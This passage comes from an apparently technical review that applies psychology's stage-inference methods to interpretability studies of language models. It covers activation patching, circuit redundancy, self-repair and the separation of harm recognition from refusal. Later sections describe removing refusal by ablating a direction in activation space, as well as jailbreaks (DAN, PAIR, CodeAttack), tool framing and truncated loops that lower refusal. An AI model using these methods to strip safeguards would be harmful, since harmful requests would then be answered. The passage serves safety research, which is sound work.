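| Condition | Answers with a persona term |
|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
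| Persona's contribution subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Substituting the additive prediction barely changed the answers, but subtracting the persona's contribution at the same site changed them no more. This test therefore can't show that the additive prediction preserved the persona.

In another test, Xu replaced the persona in the prompt with the baseline persona and inserted the real vector from the persona prompt at layer 14. The median divergence from the persona prompt's answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting the additive prediction instead reduced it to 2.84, and inserting it at up to nine layers at once didn't help much. Xu infers that the persona affects the answer mainly through attention to the words that describe it, which seems right.

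To tell the two explanations apart, we would insert a deliberately wrong vector at the same layer, such as h(B,B), which contains neither the persona nor the task. We could then calculate:

share preserved = 1 − (divergence with the additive prediction) / (divergence with the wrong vector)

If the wrong vector at layer 6 also gave a tiny divergence, such as 0.0005, the additive prediction would avoid only 20% of that divergence. If the wrong vector gave 0.4, the additive prediction would avoid 99.9% of it. Xu doesn't report this control for the early layers. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how much of a model's performance survives a simplification, and advises reporting the absolute damage alongside it. It also warns that factorial contrasts don't divide a model into independent mechanisms.

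The vectors themselves were not additive at layer 14 in Gemma. The median cosine between the combined change and the sum of the separate changes was 0.874 at the last prompt token. At that angle, the interaction must be at least 49% as long as the combined change. Xu suggests that the normalisation in the next layer may absorb some of it. Whether persona and task add at a layer may therefore depend on whether we measure the vector or its effect on the output.

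### Three orderings and the claim of three stages

Other researchers have inferred stages by comparing how different measures rank the same conditions. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave 50 tasks to Qwen3.5-4B that required a command-line tool they had broken. After the model had failed at least five times and its uncertainty had risen, they inserted a message. Technical messages suggested possible causes, while relational messages told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Each type had a first-person version ("I can see you're having difficulty") and an impersonal one ("System notice"). A fifth message scrambled the words of the first-person relational one.

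They measured how much attention the model paid to the message, the scores of eight probes for emotions, and how often the model gave up. Here are the results, with one of the probes:

| Message | Attention to message | "Desperate" probe | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Technical, first-person | 0.295 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Relational, first-person | 0.427 | −0.08 | 36% |
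| Relational, impersonal | 0.466 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Scrambled | 0.548 | 0.31 | 8% |

Santana and Vico conclude that the model has "three dissociable stages". On their account, attention depends on how unusual the wording is, the state the probes detect depends on relational content, and the model gives up only when the prompt has both relational content and the first person.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) warned in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation, so we can check this against their criterion, the reversed association. Attention and abandonment meet this criterion. Both are higher for the first-person relational message than for the impersonal technical one, but the scrambled message raises attention further while abandonment falls back to 8%. These differences are statistically significant, and a single process can't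 explain them if both measures change monotonically with the underlying process. Attention and the "desperate" probe also show a reversal.

The evidence for a third stage is weaker. Ordered from highest to lowest score on the "desperate" probe, the messages have abandonment rates of 8%, 8%, 12%, 14% and 36%, with no reversal. The "hopeful" and "sorry" probes rank the messages in a compatible order. A single process could produce this pattern if its output moved those probes gradually and made the model give up only beyond some threshold. Santana and Vico emphasise that the impersonal relational message resembled the first-person one on seven of the eight probes but rarely made the model give up. On the "desperate" probe, though, it scored closer to the first-person technical message.

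The "stubborn" probe is the best evidence for their view. It scored 0.67 for the impersonal relational message, 0.93 for the first-person relational one and 1.04 for the scrambled one, while the abandonment rates were 14%, 36% and 8%, respectively. The association is reversed, but only in one probe out of eight, and they trained the probes on short stories, which are very different from a record of failed commands. The remaining four probes reverse by 0.05 or less.

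The data also don't show that the processes are successive, because the reversed association is evidence only about how many processes there are. Layer depth can't establish their order either, because Santana and Vico read both attention and the probes from the model's last full-attention layer.

### Showing that an interaction is absent

The four unscrambled messages form a two-by-two design, and the interaction contrast for abandonment is 36 − 14 − 12 + 8 = 18 percentage points. This contrast is large, but it was not significant with 50 tasks per condition (p = 0.107), so a study of that size could easily miss a smaller interaction. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that the two factors' effects are additive.

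Interactions are hard to detect because the contrast combines the noise of all four cells. If each cell has n independent scores with standard deviation σ, then:

standard error of a main effect = σ/√n

standard error of the interaction contrast = 2σ/√n

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the right number depends on the shape of the interaction. In the constructed example, asking for a list reduces the effect of harmfulness at layer 24 from 6 to 4, a contrast of −2. If it had removed the effect entirely, the contrast would have been −6, and detecting it would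 have taken a ninth as many prompts. Matched prompts also help, because differences between topics cancel when they affect all four prompts equally.

To argue for additivity, a researcher should decide in advance which interactions would be too small to matter, and then show that the true value lies within those bounds. At layer 14 in the example, the contrast was 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15, so its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.35. This is within bounds of ±0.4, which is a fifth of the effect of harmfulness at that layer. If the standard error were 0.5, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.9. The contrast still wouldn't differ significantly from zero, but we couldn't call the effects additive.

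There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds. In a related test for pure measures, Sternberg gives 10% of the intended effects as an example of a limit, and the layer 14 data would not meet it. His own example of a vanishing interaction has a similar weakness, because the standard error in the later period was 0.34 microvolts and the 90% interval therefore extends to nearly half the effect of relatedness. He still finds the result persuasive because the interaction was close to zero at every pair of electrodes and he suspects the standard error is too large.

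Refusal scores may cluster near two extremes instead of following a bell curve, so the choice of test matters. *Testing for negligible interaction* (Cribbie, Ragoonanan and Counsell, 2016) compared tests for two-by-two designs. An existing test had close to the intended error rate when the data followed bell curves with equal spreads. When the data didn't, only a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data, was satisfactory.

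For a language model, the units to resample are the matched sets of prompts. Running the same prompt twice gives the same activations, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Shu treats each complete group of matched prompts as one observation. Xu's 48 combinations share eight personas and six tasks, so they provide less evidence about new personas than 48 unrelated combinations would. Researchers should report the spread of the contrasts as well as their mean, because the mean can hide variation. If the contrast were +2 for requests about weapons and −2 for requests about fraud, the mean would be zero even though the factors interact on both topics.

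Testing every layer creates the opposite risk, of finding interactions that aren't there. With m independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for 10 tests and 81% for 32. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the probability for a 32-layer model would be lower than 81%, but it could still be well above 5%.

Brain researchers have the same problem with time points, and often solve it by testing clusters of neighbouring points. *Changes in Aperiodic (1/f Slope) Activity During a Picture‐Word Interference Task* tests a two-by-two interaction this way. The analysis reverses the sign of the data for a random half of the participants, and repeats this 1,000 times to show how large a cluster's peak can be by chance. With a language model, one could reverse the sign for randomly chosen prompt sets, at all layers together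 to preserve the similarity between layers.

This works for detecting an interaction but not for finding where it starts. Nalborczyk and Bürkner explain in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models* that a significant cluster shows only that there is an effect somewhere inside it. They instead fit a smooth curve over time and calculate the odds of an effect at each point. In simulated data where the effect's start and end were known, this located both more accurately than the conventional methods. It might work for layers too, although a model's activations could change more abruptly from one layer to the next than a brain signal does from one millisecond to the next.

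The first significant layer also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true contrast is −0.5 at layer 18 and −1.0 at layer 20. If the estimates match these values and the standard error is 0.4, layer 20 is the first significant one. Four times as many prompt sets would halve the standard error and make layer 18 the first significant one, even though the model hadn't changed. Reporting a range is safer. In the constructed example, any interaction at layer 14 is smaller than 0.4, and there is a clear one by layer 24, so the effects on this score stop being additive somewhere between those layers.

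## Changing activations to test where a process runs

An interaction between two prompt factors shows that a model has combined them by a certain layer, but not which component combined them or whether the answer depends on the combination. To find out, researchers change the activations themselves. They can replace the output of one attention head at one token, leave everything before it untouched and let the rest of the model run as usual. Psychologists can rarely be so precise, because a sleepless night or a brain injury may affect many processes at once.

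Researchers can then treat the replacement as a factor with two levels, the original activation and the new one, and cross it with a feature of the prompt or with a second replacement.

### Patching in two directions

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe two ways of moving an activation between runs. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in", with the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" as the measure. The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations.

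In noising, the researcher reruns the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Rome" falls, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the answer. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean activation. If "Rome" returns, that activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the prompts. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

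A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron takes both words as input and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising a single component restores "Prize" only if that component is the neuron, whose clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. Similarly, a late activation that restores a refusal needn't be where the model detected the harm.

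*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that other sets of components may be equally sufficient, so a successful patch doesn't identify the only mechanism. It recommends testing both directions, which also yields an interaction contrast. The clean, noised, denoised and corrupted runs form a two-by-two design in which the factors are the prompt and the source of the component's activation:

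noising effect = clean − noised

denoising effect = denoised − corrupted

noising effect − denoising effect = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted = interaction contrast

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Noising a component lowers the clean run's difference to 1, an effect of 3, and denoising it raises the corrupted run's difference to −3.5, an effect of 0.5. The contrast between the two effects is 2.5, so this component matters mainly when the rest of the clean information is also present. If the two effects had been equal, the component's contribution would have added to that of everything else that differed between the prompts.

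### AND, OR and ADDER

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which two components can feed a third. They built a toy model in which two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, each write the number 1 (or 1.5 for A₂ in the ADDER case). If x is the total, the third component outputs max(0, x − 1) in the AND case, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) in the OR case and x in the ADDER case. Each row below is a two-by-two table of ablations, written out in a line:

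| | Both intact | A₁ removed | A₂ removed | Both removed | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR case, removing either head changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Noising corrupts one head at a time while the other stays intact, so it finds both heads in the AND and ADDER cases and neither in the OR case. Denoising restores one head at a time while the other stays corrupted, so it finds both heads in the OR and ADDER cases and neither in the AND case. The two directions give each head the same effect only in the ADDER case, where the contrast is zero.

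Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to miss OR cases. Some permanently discard each component that seems unimportant, so they find only one of the two redundant heads, depending on which they test first. Testing every combination would find both, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra component. Chen and colleagues instead search once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do.

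They tried this on GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did much more than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the method, which uses that label only for connections that noising missed. The labels also depend on taking about the same number of connections from each search. They measured damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so effects that add in logits can look more than additive. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference and find that most patching effects add when measured that way.

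In GPT-2 Small, AND connections usually came from components with different functions, and OR connections from components with the same function. ADDER connections often combined contributions from early and late layers, but they also included three heads that all copy the correct name to the output. So even if the effects of ablating two components add up, the components may be doing the same thing.

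Interactions between ablations don't have their usual meaning either. Sternberg's factors make a stage take longer, whereas an ablation deletes the stage's output. Suppose process B's only input is process A's output. Removing either process destroys the answer, and removing both does no further damage. This is the AND pattern, so two successive stages interact under ablation even though delays to them would add. Weakening the processes is closer to Sternberg's method, but the effects would still interact if the two contributions multiplied.

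The sign of the contrast is still useful. A positive contrast suggests that the components depend on each other, and a negative one suggests that either can substitute for the other. A ceiling on the measure can also produce a negative contrast, so it helps to check whether the intact model is already near the maximum.

### When later components compensate

Some redundancy appears only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one layer's attention heads seemed to make a later layer take over their function. A head's direct contribution to the output therefore predicted the damage from removing it less well than expected. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%, so a component that contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3 when ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then traced part of the effect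 to late feed-forward neurons that counteract a head's output, and do so less once the head is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can come from a later component that already opposed the removed one in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer and a later component always subtracts half of what the head adds, for a total of 1. If we remove the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, so the total falls by 1 instead of 2. The model seems to have repaired half the damage, but nothing has taken over the head's job.

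*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds. In Pythia-410M, removing ten heads one at a time increased the backup from other heads, while the suppression fell almost to zero. When the researchers cut only the ten heads' direct input to selected backup heads, those backup heads contributed about as much as before, or slightly less, so the backup wasn't just a reaction to losing that input.

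Compensation can almost completely hide what a component does. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed 63.7% of the benefit of repetition in one model but only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a community of 443 related heads destroyed 97.1%, while removing the same number of other heads destroyed 2.9%. The community was so large that its layers didn't contain enough other heads for a matched comparison, so part of the difference may come from the heads' depth in the model.

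The relation between two components can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M while the model processed ambiguous words. After 2,000 training steps, removing both heads damaged that layer's representations much more than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one GPT-2 head grew with fine-tuning. Findings about which components are redundant may therefore no longer hold after further training.

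In self-repair, later processes respond to the removal of a component, so stage inference can't treat the removal as a selective influence on one process. Researchers can measure this response by doing the ablation twice, once with the later components free to react and once with them fixed at their original activations. They can also use path patching, which sends the changed activation to only one chosen later component.

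### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have used causal tracing, a denoising form of patching, to look for the layer that holds a fact so that they can edit the fact there. They add random noise to the words that name the subject, such as "the Colosseum", and then restore the clean activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the answer "Rome".

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing results predicted how well edits worked at each layer. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer already explained. Editing five layers instead of one did not strengthen the relationship. Even when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing, the tracing results explained about a further 3%.

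Causal tracing shows where a clean activation is enough to restore an existing answer, whereas an edit has to change the weights so that the model gives a new one. The edit can do this by changing what the located layer receives or what later layers do with its output. Causal tracing is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can recover the right answer without any restoration.

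Kompella and Mahajan's edits to Sarvam-30B fit the same pattern, since they worked poorly on the components that write refusals. Finding where a process runs and finding where to intervene require separate experiments.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which suggests that the model can perform some neighbouring operations in either order. Changing the first layer made the model give possible next words nearly equal probabilities. Lad and colleagues think this layer finishes turning each token into the form that later layers use.

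Their four proposed stages rest on a different measurement for each stage:

| Proposed stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Joining word pieces | Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens |
| Building features of meaning | A probe for a word's sense, such as a river bank or a robbed bank, works best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still shows great uncertainty about the next token |
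| Converting features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the model's depth |
| Suppressing poor candidates | Neurons that demote particular tokens outnumber them in the last few layers |

They also ran some blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made its predictions more certain, as we would expect if those layers sharpen them.

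These findings support the view that different functions occur at different average depths, but they don't yet show stages in the psychologists' sense. Nobody has shown that one factor changes how word pieces are joined without changing how candidates are chosen, or the reverse. The measurements also rise and fall gradually and overlap, so one process may start before the previous one finishes. Because the measurements are averages over many tokens, a gradual curve could also come from sharp transitions at different layers for different tokens. The swaps don't settle the order, since Lad and colleagues exchanged only neighbouring layers. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the four stages a hypothesis in the conference version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

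A direct test could independently vary how many tokens a name is split into and how many next words are plausible. The first factor should change how strongly early heads attend to nearby tokens, and the second should change the uncertainty in late layers. If each factor changed only its own measure, the two processes would be separately modifiable.

### Stages in logical reasoning

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for processing stages using a task with clear parts. A typical prompt gives facts ("A is True, B is False"), an expression ("C = (not A or not B)") and a query ("C is"). At each layer, they replaced the activations for one of these parts with an average. Replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, the expression in the middle layers and the query in the late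 layers. The order was the same in all four models they tested.

The late effect of the query is unsurprising because the model predicts its answer from the last token. By the final layers, other tokens matter only if attention still moves information from them. In half the prompts, the expression came before the facts, so its tokens couldn't contain information about them, yet the facts still mattered at earlier layers than the expression did. This suggests that the order of processing doesn't simply follow word order.

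But the model doesn't seem to finish processing the facts before it moves on. Inserting the clean truth values in the late layers still moved the model towards the right answer, and did so more for harder rules (the average correlation with difficulty was 0.449). Perhaps the model uses the facts again when it can't carry everything forward at once. That would fit a sequence of processes, but not one in which each process runs only once.

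The results apply only to successful reasoning, because the analysis used only prompts that a model answered correctly in both the clean and corrupted versions. These were 35% to 77% of the prompts, depending on the model and the word order. The experiment also replaced only one part at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several parts are additive.

### The same component in different tasks

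Ablation studies often give a component a label, such as "induction head", as if it did the same thing in every task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested that assumption by keeping the facts constant and changing the question. Each prompt says whether three connections, A→B, B→C and A→C, are present. One question asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether A connects directly to C. If the first two connections are present and the third is absent, the answer to the first question is "true" and the answer to the second is "false".

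In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they changed one fact without changing the prompt. They took the difference in activations between "present" and "absent" and added it to the activations at that fact's tokens at layer 12. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in this difference and flipped some of their signs, which disrupts its content but keeps its size. They measured how much more the real change moved the answer than the control did, both for a question to which the fact was relevant and for one to which it was irrelevant. They call the first result minus the second task selectivity, which is an interaction contrast between the change of fact and the question.

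Next, they left the changed fact in place and reset later activations to their values from an unaltered run. The reset covered the tokens after the question, at layer 23 of 42 in Gemma and layer 32 of 40 in Qwen. Changing A→B in Gemma gave a selectivity of 13.14 logits, which fell to 6.43 after the reset. Scrambled resets of the same size left it at 13.30. The table shows how much the real reset removed beyond the scrambled ones, in logits:

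| Fact changed | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: removed | Qwen: selectivity | Qwen: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 13.14 | 6.87 (52%) | 36.47 | 35.21 (97%) |
| B→C | 14.14 | 5.96 (42%) | 37.57 | 36.26 (97%) |
| A→C | 17.24 | 8.60 (50%) | 52.46 | 51.30 (98%) |

In Qwen, almost all of the selective effect passed through these activations. In Gemma, about half reached the answer another way, perhaps because layers after 23 could still read the altered fact through attention. Part of this difference may arise because the reset came much later in Qwen. Resetting the last token after the final layer would remove the whole effect in any model, so a large reduction near the end is weak evidence of where the model combined the fact with the question. Resets at several different layers would be more informative.

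Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task from inside the model. They gave it prompts asking about the first fact, then added to its activations the average difference between activations on prompts asking about the second fact and on prompts asking about the first. Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, while random changes of the same size never altered an answer. Individual heads also shifted towards the second fact. In one head at layer 32 of Gemma, the second fact's share of the head's response to the facts rose by 97 percentage points. A system prompt meant to affect only the decision to refuse might likewise change what earlier components respond to, which would make stage inference less reliable.

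Yet restoring that head's original output moved Gemma's answer back by only 0.29 logits, or 1.6% of the total shift, and a similar head in Qwen accounted for 1.4%. Other heads may have the same effect, as in the OR case, or many heads may each add a little. Restoring one head at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, but restoring several together could.

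## Testing whether recognising harm and refusing are separate processes

### One direction for refusal

In 2024, interpretability researchers found that they could switch refusal off in chat models by editing one direction in activation space. As Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC*, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted. Let r be that difference, scaled to length 1, and let x be the residual-stream vector. Two edits are then possible:

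ablation: x becomes x − (x · r) r

addition: x becomes x + a r, where a sets the strength

After ablation, the models answered harmful requests, and after addition they refused harmless ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies that found further directions involved in refusal.

The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. To separate them, we need harmful prompts that the models answer or harmless prompts that they refuse.

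### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such prompts: harmful requests that a model answered, and harmless ones that it refused. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In these models, the prompt doesn't end with the user's last word, because a template adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. When the researchers deleted those tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, so they suspected that refusal takes shape there. They compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt:

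| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests that it refused | Harmless requests that it answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests that it answered | Harmful requests that it refused |

The activations group by harm at the first position and by behaviour at the second. Refused harmful requests score higher than answered harmless ones at both positions, but refused harmless requests score lower than answered harmful ones at the first position and higher at the second. This pattern is a reversed association, which counts against a single process.

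It is unsurprising that the activations at the second position matched the reply, because that position comes just before the reply and the researchers had sorted the prompts by what the model did. It is more informative that the activations at the end of the request did not match the reply.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. For Llama 2, their slides give a cosine of about 0.1 between the two, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction. Kompella and Mahajan also found the two directions nearly at right angles in Sarvam-30B. But when Rodríguez and colleagues computed both directions at the position just before the reply, their similarity was 76% to 97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. The angle depends on where researchers measure the directions and which prompts they contrast,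 so it can't show whether recognising harm and refusing are separate processes.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues put a question after the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a word of agreement now meant that the request was harmful. Zhao and colleagues give these two examples:

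| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harm direction added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harm direction subtracted | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

They conclude that the harm direction changes what the model takes the request to be, while the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal.

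The size of the first effect varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harm direction on a task of this kind and flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which matched the size of the change to that of a random direction, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

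The bomb example also shows that the answer doesn't measure harm recognition alone. Adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but it presumably didn't make the model represent bombs as harmless. It may just have made "No" more likely. The cake example can't rule this out, because the answer would stay "No" whether the direction made "No" more likely or left the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

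In a comment on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader made the related point that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the direction may not represent refusal in the ordinary sense. The researchers replied that its effect may indeed be shallower than a true refusal. One remedy would be to ask whether the request is safe in half the prompts, so that "No" means harmful, and average over both wordings. Another would be to have the model answer with arbitrary letters.

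### Why a one-way effect isn't enough

If we take the cake example at face value, the evidence looks like this:

| Change | Effect on the harm judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction | Changes it | Increases it |
| Add the refusal direction | Leaves it mostly alone | Increases it |

The harm direction affects both measures, so this result does not show mutual selective influence. We would expect this result if the two processes form a chain in which harm recognition feeds the decision to refuse. Under the subtraction rule described earlier, the refusal score is h − c, where h is the harm the model registers and c is the amount of harm needed for it to refuse. Raising h with c fixed therefore produces more refusals, as does lowering c, which leaves h unchanged.

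But a single process could produce the same one-way pattern. Suppose one quantity, E, controls both responses, and the model refuses when E is above 1 and answers "Certainly" when E is above 3. A harmless request starts at 0. If adding the refusal direction raises E to 2, the model refuses but still answers "No". If adding the harm direction raises E to 4, the model refuses and answers "Certainly". The refusal direction would then just be a weaker version of the harm direction.

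The bomb example counts against this explanation. E must already be above 3 for the model to answer "Certainly", and raising E further can't produce "No". The result that made the answer an impure measure is therefore also evidence of a second process. But Sternberg would still ask for a demonstration that changing the registered harm leaves c unchanged, which requires measuring refusal at many levels of harm.

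### Harm features and refusal features

Other evidence for a chain comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, searching separately for each of seven categories of harm. They labelled the features common to all seven categories as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features.

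They then multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features after changing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall after changing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I" as the first word, harm features changed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Same fall, random features changed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A chain from harm to refusal predicts this result, but the labels are open to question. Both sets came from features that point in nearly the same direction as refusal, so the "harm" features could be parts of the refusal process that deal specifically with drugs or violence. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do, which makes the labels somewhat more plausible.

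Yeo and colleagues didn't test whether changing refusal features affects harm features, and in some cases it can't. The refusal features were most active at the template tokens that end the prompt. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, changes there can't alter a harm feature at the earlier word "bomb". Finding no effect on that feature therefore wouldn't show that the two processes are separately modifiable.

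### Changing how much harm it takes

Rodríguez and colleagues come closer to measuring c. They gave eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with software tools. The tool version lowered the refusal rate in every model, from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B. Refusal fell even when models were shown the tools but told to reply in ordinary prose.

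The researchers plotted the probability of refusal against a reading of harm from the activations, and took the reading at which refusal reached 50% as the threshold. In all eight models the threshold was higher with tools. The gap was widest among the requests that the models registered as least harmful. Harm remained readable, since a direction learned from conversations separated harmful from benign tool requests with an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913. (AUC is a measure of separation where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

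This is good evidence that tools change how a model acts on harm, but they change other things too. The harm directions for the two settings had a cosine of only 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for directions from two halves of the same data. The settings also relied partly on different neurons. In five of the eight models, the threshold for conversation was below the least harmful of the harmful requests, so we can tell that it was lower but not by how much. The measure of harm recognition may also partly reflect refusal, because the harm and refusal directions nearly coincided in this study.

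Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal, can act as factors too. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds in Llama-3.1-8B, using only prompts that worked:

| Attack | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which asks the model to play a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

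The DAN and PAIR jailbreaks form a double dissociation, which is better evidence of two processes than a one-way effect. But PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction and the model complied anyway, so activity along that direction can't be a pure measure of the decision to refuse. In Yeo and colleagues' study, successful rewordings lowered the activity of Llama's refusal features by 40% and its harm features by 10%. In Gemma, they lowered it by 73% and 49%, so the effect was much less selective for refusal.

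### Running a model with fewer loops

Looped models let researchers vary the amount of computation without changing the prompt. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) mostly used the Ouro family, which normally passes each token through its whole stack of layers four times. They stopped the models after one, two or three loops and fed the result straight to the output matrix, leaving the weights unchanged.

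They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal, with a check for common openings such as "I cannot". Here are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning. The refusal gap is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues don't report d′ and c, but we can calculate them from the refusal rates with the signal detection formulas given earlier:

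| Loops | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | d′ | c | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 2.83 | 0.27 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.785 | 2.53 | 0.20 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 2.08 | 0.50 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.308 |

Meanwhile, a probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after a single loop. Its AUC was 0.967, against 0.986 at full depth.

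Models that run fewer loops also write worse, and a judge may count rambling as compliance. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded overly repetitive replies. At one loop, this filter left only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts. At two loops, it kept 99% of the replies to harmful prompts, and the refusal gap had already fallen by a fifth. The decline also appeared when they cut the replies at every depth to equal length, and when they forced the model to stop reasoning and answer.

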